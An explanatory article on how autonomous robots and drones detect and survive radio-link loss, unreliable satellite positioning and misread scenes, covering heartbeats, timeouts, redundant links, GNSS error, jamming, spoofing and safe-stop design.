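# Radio-Link Loss, Unreliable Satellite Positioning and Unfamiliar Scenes in Autonomous Robots, and the Design of Safe Stops

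## What an autonomous robot needs from its radio link, its position fix and its training data

An autonomous robot moves and carries out a task without a person steering it from moment to moment. Examples include driverless taxis, survey drones, warehouse carriers and the small wheeled robots that deliver food along city pavements. Most of them use three inputs that can fail while the robot is moving. A radio link, usually over the mobile phone network or Wi-Fi, connects the robot to people and servers elsewhere. Satellite positioning (GNSS, of which the American GPS is the best-known system) uses the timing of satellite signals to locate the robot on a map. Neural networks, trained on large collections of example images and other recordings, identify objects such as kerbs, cyclists and red lights in the sensor readings.

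Most designs stop the robot when one of these inputs fails. Stopping is usually right, but a stopped robot can cause problems too, as happened when large numbers of driverless cars halted in San Francisco in December 2025 and in Wuhan in March 2026. Whether stopping helps depends on which input the robot has lost, how soon it can detect the loss, and where the robot is at the time.

### Once round the control loop

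Robots work in a loop, as described in *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that use learned models. Sensors measure the robot and its surroundings, models select an action, controllers turn the action into motor commands, and new measurements show the effect and inform the next choice. For road vehicles, Ingenia's *How do self-driving cars navigate roads and traffic?* splits the middle of the loop into recognising objects, predicting what other road users will do and finding the safest path. A delivery robot waiting at a kerb has to do all of this before it can cross.

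An autonomous robot first has to sense its surroundings. Starship Technologies, which runs delivery robots in about 20 countries, equips them with twelve cameras, ultrasonic sensors and radar. Other robots also use lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Price has influenced the choice of sensors from early on. In *How neural networks help delivery robots navigate*, Pärnamaa (2018) described Starship's problem as managing with little computing power and no lidar. MIT Technology Review's *Why sidewalk delivery robots still need safety drivers* (2018) quoted a colleague of his who considered every sensor on a robot at the target price of $2,250 "quite crappy".

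The robot also has to estimate its position. Starship claims on a customer help page, *What can we help you with?*, that computer vision and GPS together are accurate "down to the inch", but it doesn't say under what conditions. A satellite receiver alone would not be that accurate in a city, because tall buildings interfere with the signals. Fortune (2026) describes a delivery robot being several feet off at the customer's door as a result. At a crossing, the same error could lead the robot to place itself on the pavement when it is in the traffic lane. Builders therefore combine several sensors. The research robot in *Leveraging Sidewalk Robots for Walkability-Related Analyses* (2025), which drove around a Stockholm campus, carried a stereo camera, a lidar, an inertial unit (which measures acceleration and rotation) and a high-precision satellite receiver.

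The next steps are recognition and prediction, which rely mostly on trained networks. Serve Robotics, an American company with more than 2,000 pavement robots, reports in its annual filing for 2025 (*Form 10-K*) that its models identify pavement surfaces, intersections, traffic signals, obstacles, pedestrians and vehicles, among other things, and predict the paths of anything moving.

Planning is then a choice between going, waiting and backing up. Starship maps its delivery areas in advance and allows its robots to cross only at chosen points, according to *Robots and road users* (Starship, 2022). The robot detects moving objects up to 90 metres away, waits if a vehicle is near, and sometimes starts to cross and then reverses. It hesitates because it has little time to cross. A car at 30 miles an hour covers 90 metres in a little under seven seconds, and a robot at about 4 miles an hour,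 the speed Starship gives for its machines, needs roughly five and a half seconds to cross a road ten metres wide. That leaves about a second to spare, and a car at 40 miles an hour would arrive before the robot had finished crossing.

Finally the motors turn and the loop starts again. It must repeat often, typically many times a second, because the street keeps changing while the computer works. Gao and colleagues note that a target can be geometrically correct when the software computes it but out of date by the time the machine moves.

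The robot uses the satellite fix to estimate its position, which in turn affects its choice of map and permitted crossing points. It uses the trained network for recognition and prediction. The radio link mostly runs alongside this loop, bringing in the delivery order, sending out video and, at some crossings, letting a remote person help.

### What runs on board and what a distant person does

A remote operator can assist a robot or drive it. In remote assistance, the operator answers queries from the robot or suggests a path, while the robot keeps driving itself. In remote driving, the operator steers and brakes in real time. If the radio link fails, a remotely driven vehicle has no driver, while a remotely assisted one loses access to advice.

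In February 2026 the American senator Edward Markey asked companies that run driverless vehicles whether their remote staff drove the vehicles or only advised them. Seven replied. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) said that staff could give Aurora's driverless trucks only information and advice, and could not control the steering, brakes or accelerator remotely. It added that a truck acted on a suggestion only if it could do so safely. In an example from Motional's reply, a car meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point, stops, and sends a remote agent a description of the scene with a proposed plan. The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get round the blockage, but the car still will not move if its sensors detect an object in its path.

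Delay is the main reason for the preference. In its reply, Waymo gave the median one-way delay as about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. Video has to reach the driver and a command has to return to the car, so with a driver abroad the round trip would take about half a second, not counting the driver's reaction time. At 30 miles an hour the car covers nearly seven metres in that time. This delay is acceptable when suggesting a route round a parked lorry but too long for an emergency brake command.

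The two practices overlap somewhat. Tesla replied that its operators may take direct control as a last resort, starting at 2 miles an hour or less and going no faster than 10. Waymo's staff have a tool that can prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 miles an hour with the steering at a fixed angle, though Waymo said nobody had used it outside training. Delivery robots have been closer to remote driving. Serve's supervisors watch the fleet by video and help at intersections, but a robot's automatic braking overrides any command that would cause a collision. When Coco Robotics launched a new model in March 2026, one of its selling points was that it could run without remote human drivers, according to TechRepublic's *Delivery Robots Hit Streets Backed by Niantic’s Pokémon GO-Era Mapping* (2026).

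Almost all of this comes from the companies themselves. Waymo did have an outside body, TÜV SÜD, audit its programme in 2025, including whether the work counted as assistance or as driving. But Waymo, May Mobility and Aurora would not tell the senator how often their vehicles ask for help, and without that number outsiders can't judge how much a fleet depends on its link. Motional said that unusual static obstacles made up about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and make up about 6% now, a change it credits to better lane-changing and avoidance. These figures are shares of requests, not counts, but they suggest that a car that handles more scenes by itself needs less help from the person on the link.

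### How the dependence varies between robots

A typical machine of each type leans on the three inputs roughly as follows. Individual designs differ, sometimes a lot.

| Robot | Radio link | Satellite positioning | Trained perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless car | Advice and fleet management; driving runs on board | Moderate: many cars also match lidar or camera data to a stored map | Very high |
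| Pavement delivery robot | Moderate to high: supervisors help at some crossings | Moderate to high, with cameras as a second source | High |
| Small drone | High under a remote pilot, low on a preloaded route | High outdoors: the usual defence against drifting with the wind | Often low in open air, high near obstacles |
| Warehouse robot | High: a central server assigns jobs and right of way | None: floor markers or an indoor map take its place | Often low: a laser scanner can halt the robot for any object, whatever it is |

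The warehouse robot needs so little because its owner controls the building. Engineers can lay markers on the floor, keep visitors out and install as many Wi-Fi points as they like. Serve's Moxi robots, which carry medicines and lab samples in hospitals, also need no satellites, but they share corridors and lifts with patients and staff, so they rely on onboard sensors and learned models to navigate. Designers have less control over a city street than over a warehouse or a hospital.

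### Failures that show and failures that do not

The three inputs also differ in how their failures come to light, and much of the engineering follows from this.

A lost radio link is easy to detect because messages stop arriving. If the robot expects a message several times a second and none arrives, its software can start a timer and act when the timer runs out. This method can't distinguish a failed transmitter from a signal blocked by a tunnel, and a slow link is harder to judge than a lost one.

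A robot can sometimes detect a bad position fix by comparing its sensors. If the satellite fix jumps fifteen metres while the wheels have rolled only one, at least one source is wrong. Some positioning systems also report on their own quality. According to Fortune, the camera-based system that Niantic Spatial supplies to Coco can signal when its input is imperfect. But an error that grows slowly, or that affects every source alike, may not cause enough disagreement to trigger an alarm. *Learning to Navigate Sidewalks in Outdoor Environments* (2021) describes tests of a walking robot that followed real pavements between GPS waypoints. The signal was stable most of the time, but occasionally it lagged or turned noisy, which made the software switch waypoints wrongly and the robot leave the pavement. At other times the robot lost track of its position but stayed on walkable ground, because its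 learned steering gave priority to the pavement's edges.

A robot may misread a scene without any sign of error. A recognition network produces an answer for every image, including images unlike anything in its training data, and a wrong answer has the same format as a right one and may even have a high confidence score. The robot can then drive at something its software has labelled as free space, even though its brakes and radio link work and its position fix is correct. Engineers call this a silent failure. Remote assistance gives little protection against it, because in most of these systems the vehicle has to request help, and it sends no request if its software detects nothing unusual. The University of York's web page *Defining understanding requirements* describes a machine that anticipates its own failures as the best outcome, and one that can at least explain them afterwards as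 the second best.

The cause of a robot's crash can be hard to determine afterwards. On 23 March 2026 a Serve robot in Chicago was almost halfway past a bus shelter when it veered and went through the glass. A Coco robot crashed in much the same way in another neighbourhood a day later. Popular Science's *Delivery robots keep crashing into bus shelters* reported that neither company had given a cause, though Serve told CBS News that it had opened an investigation. Coco had announced its switch to Niantic Spatial's positioning less than two weeks earlier, and people online speculated about a connection. A drifting position fix, glass that the network mistook for open air, a steering fault or a supervisor's mistaken command would all have looked the same to a bystander, so the crashes are not evidence for any one of them.

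### Operating limits, fallbacks and the safe state

Designers first narrow the problem by limiting the robot to an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which it is designed to operate, such as road types, speeds and weather. Road crossings were outside this domain for the walking robot of 2021. The researchers had not trained it to cross roads, so a person helped it across each time. These limits only help if a person or an onboard system detects when the robot has passed them. This is easy for a mapped boundary but much harder for fog that thickens along the way.

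When the robot can no longer safely continue its task as planned, it needs a fallback, meaning whatever it does instead. The fallback should end in a safe state, where the machine can remain at acceptably low risk until help comes or the fault clears. Regulators of automated road vehicles call this a minimal risk condition. A fail-safe system goes to its safe state after a fault. Serve's robots, for example, have a mechanical brake that stops them completely if the power, the electronics or the computer fails. A fail-operational system keeps working after a fault long enough to reach a safe state somewhere else. A truck in the middle lane of a motorway needs this because it must still steer and brake its way to the shoulder. Neither property by itself helps when a robot misreads a scene. Serve's brake would not engage, for instance, because the power, the electronics and the computer would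 all still be working.

The default safe state for a robot on the ground is standing still, in large part because of physics. Starship's robot weighs about 80 pounds empty and carries around 60 joules of kinetic energy at 4 miles an hour, compared with about 180,000 for a two-tonne car at 30. The robot can stop almost at once, and then it has no kinetic energy to hurt anyone. Stopping also gives a remote assistant time to help, since someone who needs ten seconds to make sense of a scene is too slow for a moving car but fast enough for a parked one. The safety margin shrinks as delivery robots get faster, because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed. At 13 miles an hour, the speed of Coco's new model, each kilogram carries more than ten times the energy it does at 4.

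However, whether it is safe to stop depends on where the robot is. Digital Trends noted that a Starship robot stops when it meets an obstacle on the pavement because that is the safest response, but stopping on a driveway or halfway across a street blocks vehicles. The robot has to learn to behave differently in those places.

Some machines don't have that option. A multi-rotor drone stays up only while its motors run, and hovering drains the battery. A one-kilogram drone at 50 metres has about 490 joules of potential energy, some eight times the energy of the rolling delivery robot, and it falls if the power is cut. It has to keep flying, and keep estimating its height and position, until it is on the ground. A two-legged robot has a similar problem. It needs constant small corrections to stay standing, and if its joint motors go slack, it can fall on people or objects next to it. To stop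 safely, both machines need a controlled descent, which requires working sensors, power and computing when some of these may have just failed.

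## How a robot loses its radio link, and how it finds out

A remote operator's command travels from their computer over the internet to the company's servers, then by radio from a mast to the robot's modem, and finally to the robot's own software. Video takes the same route in reverse. A fault anywhere along the route can cut the robot off, and most of these faults look alike to the robot because messages either stop or arrive late.

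### Causes, from the air to the server

Distance weakens every radio signal. In free space, with nothing in the way, the loss in decibels is

L = 20 log₁₀(4πd / λ)

where d is the distance and λ is the wavelength, about 15 centimetres at the 2 gigahertz that many phone networks use. Decibels are a logarithmic scale on which 10 dB means a factor of ten in power. Doubling d adds 20 log₁₀ 2, or 6 dB, whatever the starting distance, so the receiver gets a quarter of the power. At 2 gigahertz the loss is about 98 dB over one kilometre and 104 dB over two. A link with 24 dB to spare at one kilometre could therefore stretch to 16 kilometres, four doublings away.

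Obstruction usually matters more than distance, and it happens faster. A building that weakens the signal by 20 dB has the same effect as moving ten times as far from the mast, and a robot can roll behind a building in a second or two. Chintareddy, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) measured a similar difference in *A Vertical Look at UAV Connectivity in the Wild*, flying drones with a modem on Verizon's 4G network over semi-rural land in the United States. Over ten flights totalling about four and a half hours, they found that Verizon's signal was 15 to 20 dB stronger at around 100 metres up than near the ground, where terrain and vegetation obstructed it.

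Fading is a faster variation in signal strength. Radio waves reach the robot both directly and by reflection from walls, vehicles and the road, and at some points the copies cancel out. These weak spots can be half a wavelength apart, which is 7.5 centimetres at 2 gigahertz, so a robot moving at 15 metres a second may cross one every five milliseconds. Modems recover most of the lost data by sending it again, which adds delay. If the robot stops in a weak spot, its signal may stay weak.

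A phone network is divided into cells, and a moving robot has to switch from one to the next in what is called a handover. The network typically makes a handover when a neighbouring cell becomes stronger than the current one by a set margin, such as 3 dB. In one hour-long drone flight, Chintareddy's team found that handovers were more frequent where the signal was stronger. The drone made 217 handovers, at a rate of 2.2 a minute near the ground and 7.1 a minute at height, where the modem could pick up many distant cells at similar strength and small fluctuations were enough to trigger a switch. Slightly more than half of the handovers shortened the round-trip delay. The largest increase in delay was 275 milliseconds, twice the largest reduction.

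Cars have the same trouble at corners. Fezeu, Carpenter and colleagues (2025), in *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks*, drove about 70 loops around central Minneapolis over six months, on three routes of 4 to 6 kilometres. A person drove the car while it streamed recorded sensor data to a server in the same region, mostly over T-Mobile's 5G network. The network delay of a video frame rose from about 48 milliseconds before a handover from one cell to another to 89 milliseconds during it. On turns, the car sometimes switched to a new cell and back within 15 seconds, and these needless switches raised the delay by 56 to 85%.

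Congestion affects uploads most. Phone companies design their networks mainly for downloads, while a remotely driven vehicle mainly uploads. T-Mobile's network in Minneapolis averaged 527 megabits a second down to the car and 78 up from it. One camera needed 8 megabits a second, but a detailed lidar stream needed 277. When two vehicles sent lidar data at once, each got about half the radio capacity and the median delay more than doubled. This was a stress test, since even one such stream exceeded the uplink's capacity. A crowd of phone users could have the same effect on a smaller stream.

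Interference is unwanted signal from other transmitters, including the phone network's own masts. In the hour-long drone flight, 26 of the 217 handovers followed a drop in signal quality caused by interference, and all 26 happened while the drone was high up. Jamming is deliberate interference, in which a transmitter broadcasts noise on the link's frequencies. Path loss weakens this noise less if the jammer is nearby. If a jammer has the same power as the mast but is half as far from the robot, its noise arrives 6 dB stronger than the mast's signal. If the jammer also covers the satellite band, the robot loses its position fix at the same time.

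Finally, the radio can work while nothing responds at the other end, for example because the server has crashed or the control room has lost power. ArduPilot's *GCS Failsafe*, a guide to widely used free autopilot software, lists an operator switching off the ground station as one cause of link loss. The modem can still report full signal strength when the ground station is off, so a robot that checked only signal strength would miss the failure.

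### Old pictures and old commands

A slow link can be worse than a lost one because the operator still sees believable video of the street and steers by it. The robot then carries out commands that suited its position a moment earlier.

A quick network test can miss much of the delay between a robot's camera and its operator's screen. In *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving*, Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues (2025) drove a Kia Soul remotely over 5G and measured an average camera-to-screen delay of 202 milliseconds, although a message could make the round trip over the network in 47. If the upload took about half of that round trip, the network accounted for about 24 of the 202 milliseconds, and the cameras, video encoding, decoding and display took the rest. At 15 metres a second (54 kilometres an hour), a car travels about three metres in 202 milliseconds.

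For remote driving, the 5G Automotive Association, an industry body, asks for video to arrive within 100 milliseconds and commands within 20. Fezeu and colleagues cite studies in which people could generally steer remotely when the video delay was under 100 milliseconds. Steering got worse quickly above that and was nearly impossible beyond 500 milliseconds.

The average delays in Minneapolis come fairly close to these limits, but the longest delays do not. With raw video from the front camera, the median network delay was 73.5 milliseconds, yet 8.7% of frames took more than half a second. Compressing the video with H.265 helped a great deal, and only 0.49% of frames took longer than 100 milliseconds from capture to decoding. At 30 frames a second, that is about 88 late frames in a ten-minute drive. They would hardly matter if they were spread evenly, but Fezeu and colleagues warn that bad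 frames can bunch together. If all 88 came in a row, the operator would have late video for nearly three seconds. Commands to the car were faster, with a median delay of 17 milliseconds, though 36% missed the 20-millisecond target.

The worst delays came when upload capacity dropped suddenly and new frames had to queue behind old ones. In one loop with video from three cameras, the delay climbed from a tenth of a second to four seconds, and such episodes could last more than half a minute. A vehicle moving at 15 metres a second travels 60 metres in four seconds. Streaming software can reduce its data rate to clear the queue, but WebRTC, a common system for video calls, took about ten seconds to react to one such drop.

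Chintareddy's team tested Verizon and Starlink side by side on two drone flights and found that delay depended heavily on the network. About 80% of Verizon's round trips took under 150 milliseconds, while 95% of Starlink's took under 50. Starlink's advantage may not carry over to a city, where masts are closer together and buildings hide much of the sky. On both links, about 65% of upload measurements were below 5 megabits a second, less than the 8 that a single camera needed in Minneapolis.

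A driver can partly adapt to a steady lag by steering a little early, but not to jitter, which is variation in the delay. The receiving computer can smooth out jitter by holding every frame for a fixed time before showing it, but this adds delay. Losing a single packet can smear the picture until the next complete frame arrives, because compressed video mostly carries the changes between frames. If a command to turn left gets through and the command to straighten up does not, the robot may keep turning.

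The robot therefore has to put a time limit on every direct command. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, the safety guide for another free drone autopilot, explains that a drone under manual control keeps following the last stick position it received until a timer runs out. The guide tells builders to keep that timer short.

### Heartbeats, timestamps and watchdogs

The timer that detects a lost link usually depends on a heartbeat, a small message that the ground station sends at fixed intervals, such as once a second. Each heartbeat restarts the timer. If the timer reaches a preset limit, the timeout, the robot treats the link as lost and starts its fallback. Heartbeats should go in both directions, because a link can fail in only one. If the robot receives every command but its video doesn't reach the operator, the operator's console has to detect the failure.

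A lost link can be hard to detect because the receiver on a hobby drone or small rover is a separate device that passes stick positions to the autopilot, and it may keep sending output after the radio signal has gone. According to ArduPilot's *Failsafes*, the guide for ground robots, the autopilot checks whether the receiver has gone completely silent or is sending a throttle value below a set minimum. Builders can configure many receivers to send such a low value when they lose the transmitter's signal. If a receiver repeated the last stick position instead, the autopilot would detect neither sign and the rover would keep driving.

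A timer also can't detect a constant delay. Suppose the ground station sends a heartbeat every second and each one arrives four seconds late. The robot still gets one heartbeat a second, so its timer never runs out, even though its commands are all four seconds old. To catch this, the sender can timestamp every command, and the robot can reject any command older than a set limit. A sequence number also lets the robot discard commands that arrive out of order.

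Timestamps from two computers give the correct delay only if their clocks agree. In Minneapolis, the researchers synchronised the car's computer with the server before each loop, then measured the remaining difference with 1,000 samples and corrected for it. Designers can avoid the problem by using only the robot's clock. The robot stamps each video frame, the operator's console sends back the stamp of the latest displayed frame with each command, and the robot subtracts that stamp from the current time. The result is the delay that matters for steering, which is the age of the picture the operator was looking at plus the time the command took to return.

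A robot can also keep receiving heartbeats from an operator's console that no longer works, because a ground-station program may send them from a background task that keeps running after the rest of the program has frozen. The remedy is a watchdog, a timer that takes action unless working software keeps resetting it. MAVSDK's *Heartbeat Watchdog* describes one for programs that communicate with drones. The main program has to call a function regularly, and if the calls stop for longer than the timeout, the heartbeats stop too. The drone's own timer then runs out as if the radio had failed. Programmers have to switch this feature on, and the shortest timeout they can set is two seconds.

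The watchdog can detect a freeze in the code that reads the operator's controls and sends commands if the heartbeat call is in that code, because the freeze also stops the heartbeat. If the call is in a separate loop that does nothing else, the watchdog only confirms that this loop is running.

Spacecraft engineers adopted link-loss timers early on, because nobody can walk up to a probe and restart it. An onboard command-loss timer resets whenever a command arrives from Earth. If it runs out, the software assumes that the receiver has failed and may switch to a backup receiver, put the craft in a safe mode, or both. This assumption can be wrong, because the timer also runs out when controllers send nothing for too long. A robot on a street also cannot tell from silence alone whether its receiver has failed, and it has far less time to find out.

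### How long to wait

After the last heartbeat, a robot travels a distance equal to its speed times the timeout before it declares the link lost. At 15 metres a second with a one-second timeout, it travels 15 metres before it starts braking. Halving the timeout shortens this distance by 7.5 metres but turns more brief dropouts into needless stops.

In the drone measurements, 29 of the 5,159 packets sent over Verizon (0.56%) went missing. Suppose a robot on that link expects one heartbeat a second, and each heartbeat independently has that 0.56% chance of getting lost. If the robot treated a single missing heartbeat as link loss, it would raise a false alarm about every three minutes on average. Requiring two misses in a row would lengthen the average interval to roughly nine hours, and requiring three would lengthen it to about two months.

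A three-second timeout would cause more false alarms than this calculation suggests, because real losses are not independent. A handover or a passing lorry can block several heartbeats in a row. Sending heartbeats ten times a second would let a half-second timeout tolerate several isolated losses, but a dropout longer than half a second would still trigger it. Engineers therefore need to know how long the gaps on their route last, which they can't work out from a delivery rate.

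Published settings for how long a drone waits before treating its link as lost vary widely. ArduPilot's default for multi-rotor drones is five seconds without a ground-station heartbeat, in which time a drone flying at 15 metres a second would travel 75 metres. *Supported MAVLink Parameters*, from the American drone maker Skydio, gives half a second for manual control. *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger*, from the manufacturer DeltaQuad, gives 60 seconds for the telemetry link, or 900 metres at the same speed. The difference makes sense because a drone under manual control has only an old stick position to follow when the link drops, whereas a drone on a preloaded route can carry on without instructions.

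PX4 has separate timers for manual control, the data link to the ground station, and the "offboard" link, through which an external computer steers the drone. The safety guide does not give their default lengths, so a builder has to check the settings of the particular version and vehicle. ArduPilot's *Radio Failsafe* likewise describes a separate timer for the pilot's hand controller. ArduPilot's ground-station timer stays inactive if no ground station has ever connected.

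ArduPilot's developers worried about false alarms from the start. Mackay (2014), in *Copter GCS failsafe*, discussed a proposal to trigger the fallback after five seconds without contact, even for pilots who weren't flying through the ground station. He worried that if someone connected a ground station and later unplugged it, the drone would unexpectedly fly home or land. A false alarm is disruptive in ArduPilot because the drone stays in its fallback mode after the link returns, until the pilot selects another mode.

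A user in the ArduPilot forum thread *Failsafe Changes* reported constant link-loss alarms while his screen was still updating. His radio sent fewer telemetry messages than the ground software expected. A reply suggested that the timeout might be too short for that radio and advised him to switch the alarm off for now, though another comment described five seconds as already fairly long. This is only one user's report, but it shows how false alarms can lead people to switch off the protection altogether.

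A robot can respond to a lost link in two stages. By default, PX4 makes a drone hold its position for a set time after most alarms before starting a more drastic fallback. Its guide suggests a longer hold for long-range flights, where the link often drops briefly. ArduPilot's *Plane Failsafe Function* describes a similar arrangement for fixed-wing aircraft, with one action after a short timeout and another after a long one. A ground robot could slow down after half a second without a signal and stop after two seconds. If it slows to half speed, it covers half the distance while it waits, and it loses only a little time if the link returns. This works less well on a fast road, where slowing down suddenly can cause a crash.

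### What a second link adds

Carrying a second radio link reduces the time a robot spends out of contact, but common-cause failures, in which one fault takes down both links, limit the benefit. Suppose each of two phone networks is unavailable to the robot 1% of the time, or about 14 minutes a day. If their failures were independent, both would be down at once only 0.01% of the time, or about nine seconds a day. But if a shared cause takes both down 0.2% of the time, the robot loses contact for about three minutes a day, however reliable each network is otherwise.

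Using two carriers helps with handovers, weak coverage and local congestion, because these problems rarely affect both networks at once. Fezeu's team tested switching the video between T-Mobile and Verizon, depending on which had more upload capacity. In the example they show, the total delay stayed below 100 milliseconds except when capacity fell so suddenly that the software misjudged it. They preferred this to splitting each frame between the two networks, because a split frame isn't complete until the slower half arrives. Commands are small enough to send in full over both networks, and the robot can use whichever copy arrives first.

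Infrastructure that the carriers share is harder to detect from the robot. The carriers may rent space on the same mast, draw power from the same substation or run their cables through the same duct. A jammer that covers both carriers' bands blocks both links. On the robot, the two modems may share a battery, an antenna housing and a computer.

A satellite link does not use the local masts, so it can keep working when a power cut shuts them down. It needs a clear view of the sky, which rules out tunnels and many narrow streets. It can also be sensitive to the antenna's angle. When Chintareddy's team tilted the Starlink terminal 60 degrees towards the south on the ground, the round-trip time exceeded 800 milliseconds and almost no data got through. In flight, with the terminal mounted flat, banking and pitching had no significant effect. Starlink lost 0.69% of packets, slightly more than Verizon,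 but it is still useful as a backup because it fails for different reasons.

An optical-fibre tether replaces the radio link. Some military drones unspool a thin fibre behind them as they fly. Light in a good fibre loses only about 0.2 dB per kilometre, and neither obstacles nor radio jammers weaken it while the fibre is intact. But the fibre can snag or snap, and its length limits the robot's range. It would be impractical on a city street, where traffic and pedestrians cross behind the robot.

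Having several links does not help if they all end at the same failed server. A robot with two phone networks and a satellite terminal would lose its heartbeat on all three at once, and so would every other robot that depends on that server. A second server in another city, with its own power supply and network connection, protects against a local outage, but not against a software fault that both servers share or a bad update that the company installs on both.

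## How satellite positioning fails, and how a robot detects and outlasts the failure

A robot that has lost its radio link still needs to know where it is, because its fallback may be to clear a crossing, pull over or fly home. The robot's software can detect at once when the satellite receiver gives no position. A wrong position is more dangerous because it can look normal.

### Four unknowns and at least four satellites

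Each positioning satellite broadcasts the time and the details of its own orbit. The receiver records when the signal arrives, works out how long it travelled and multiplies by the speed of light to get a distance. The satellite has an atomic clock, but the receiver has only a cheap quartz one, and a clock error of one microsecond changes the distance by 300 metres. Engineers therefore call the result a pseudorange. For satellite i it is

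ρᵢ = √[(xᵢ − x)² + (yᵢ − y)² + (zᵢ − z)²] + cb + εᵢ

where (xᵢ, yᵢ, zᵢ) is the satellite's position, (x, y, z) is the receiver's, c is the speed of light, b is the receiver's clock error, and εᵢ covers everything else, such as delays in the atmosphere, reflections and electrical noise.

The receiver has to find x, y, z and b, so it needs at least four satellites. It starts from a rough guess, compares the pseudoranges predicted for that guess with the measured ones, corrects the guess and repeats until the corrections become tiny. With more than four satellites, no position fits every pseudorange exactly, so the receiver picks the position with the smallest sum of squared differences.

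The same calculation gives the exact time, which many robots use to set their clocks. A false fix can therefore cause errors in the timestamps on commands and video as well as in the position.

The accuracy of the fix also depends on where the satellites are in the sky. Suppose a robot is in a street with one satellite on each side, both at elevation e above the horizon. If the robot moves y metres to the right, its distance from the left satellite grows by y cos e and its distance from the right one shrinks by the same amount. The difference between the two pseudoranges changes by 2y cos e, and the clock error cancels out. If each pseudorange has a random error of σ, the difference has an error of √2 σ, so the robot's position across the street has an error of

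σ_y = σ / (√2 cos e)

With σ at 3 metres and the satellites 30 degrees above the horizon, this comes to 2.4 metres. With the satellites at 75 degrees it is 8.2 metres, although the receiver measures each distance just as well. Engineers call this magnification dilution of precision. It is common in cities, because 37-metre buildings on both sides of a 20-metre street hide everything below about 75 degrees from a robot in the middle.

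Ordinary GPS is accurate to between 1 and 5 metres under an open sky, according to *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (Reid, Houts and colleagues, 2019). Better receivers can be accurate to a few centimetres by using corrections from ground stations, but they still need a clear view of the satellites.

### Blocked and reflected signals

In a tunnel or an underground car park, the receiver gets no signal and loses its fix. Partial blockage is more common. A ground robot that receives signals from only three satellites can still get a fix by taking its height from a map, which leaves three unknowns, but any error in that height affects the other coordinates.

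Reflections, which engineers call multipath, do more harm because the receiver keeps reporting a position. A building may hide a satellite from the robot while the signal still arrives by bouncing off the wall across the street. If that wall is d metres from the robot and faces the satellite, the reflection adds 2d cos e to the path, where e is the satellite's elevation angle. For a wall 10 metres away and a satellite at 45 degrees, the pseudorange is 14 metres too long, and the error can't be detected from that measurement alone. The computed position then shifts by several metres, in a direction that depends on the other satellites. The error is usually smaller if the direct signal also arrives and overlaps with the reflected one.

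A moving robot passes through a changing pattern of reflections, so some of the error averages out. A robot waiting at a kerb may receive the same reflections for minutes, and its position estimate can settle in the wrong place. Receivers can ignore low satellites, whose signals are more likely to have bounced, but in a narrow street this leaves the usable satellites closer together in the sky, which makes the estimate less precise. Using GPS together with Galileo and the Russian and Chinese systems helps more, because it puts more satellites in the visible strip of sky.

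### Jamming and spoofing

Positioning satellites transmit with about the power of a couple of light bulbs, and their signals travel more than 20,000 kilometres to reach the ground (Hunt, 2026, *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*). The signal from an equally powerful transmitter one kilometre away would arrive 400 million times stronger. On the ground, the satellite signal is weaker than the receiver's own electrical noise, and the receiver can pick it out only by matching it against the satellite's known code. A jammer therefore needs very little power to drown it out.

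Jamming usually makes the fix disappear or become visibly noisy, so a robot can detect it and switch to other sensors. A country's own military can also be the source. In May 2026 the American military had warned pilots that it would jam GPS over part of New Mexico, and a medical plane lost its GPS there during the jamming. The plane later hit a mountain, killing all four people on board. WTOP News' *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane’s GPS system before it crashed* (2026) reports that investigators have not yet determined the cause. An air traffic controller had got the jamming switched off, and allowed it to resume after the pilots said they could see the airport. The pilots could also have used ground-based navigation, so the loss of GPS alone does not explain the crash.

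Spoofing is harder to detect. A transmitter imitates the satellites, and the receiver locks on to the stronger false signals and computes a position the spoofer has chosen. Hunt reports that spoofing has moved airliners' positions on cockpit maps by miles, disturbed their clocks and set off "pull up" warnings at safe heights. A single false fix can likewise cause errors in a robot's clock, map and route planner.

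*Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes a demonstration in which a University of Texas team used false satellite positioning signals to make a drone descend. The Department of Homeland Security had invited the team to the test, which took place in June 2012 at the White Sands range in New Mexico. The drone, which weighed about 10 pounds, was hovering some 60 feet up while a transmitter about 620 metres away sent it the false signals. These made it appear to be rising, so the autopilot flew it down. A safety pilot stood by to stop the drone from drifting out of control.

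The drone measured its height with an altimeter and did not use the height from GPS. But its software still used the vertical speed from GPS to predict the next height, and this was enough to bring the drone down. To know how far a robot depends on satellites, a designer has to trace every quantity that the receiver supplies.

The team claimed only short-term control of the drone. Steering a drone by GPS spoofing requires always knowing its true position to within metres, though Shepard and colleagues considered it easy to make one crash. The drone's mode for flying without GPS had been off, as its maker, Adaptive Flight, pointed out in Unmanned Systems Technology's *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests* (2012), so the test does not show how well that mode would have worked. Kerns, Shepard and colleagues later published the theory behind such attacks, along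 with the demonstration, in *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing* (2014).

Six months before the test, Iran had captured an American surveillance drone. An Iranian engineer claimed that jamming the radio link had made the drone fly home by GPS, and that false positions had then led it to land in Iran. Shepard and colleagues called the Iranian claims highly questionable, but a drone that returns home after losing its link does need a correct position to get there.

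### Interference in 2025 and 2026

Most official figures come from aviation. Latvia's air navigation service recorded 26 cases of GPS interference in 2022 and 1,276 in 2025, according to bb.lv's *GPS-помех над Латвией стало меньше, но проблема не исчезла* (2026). In the first ten months of 2026 it recorded 848, 27.7% fewer than in the same months of 2025. For the wider Baltic region, TRT World's *Russian GPS jamming disrupted 123,000 flights over Baltic airspace* cites a report by the region's governments, covering January to April 2025, which found that interference affected 27.4% of flights in April. Worldwide, a researcher quoted by Hunt put the number at around 900 flights a day in 2026. These figures can't be added or compared directly, because some count reported cases and others count flights.

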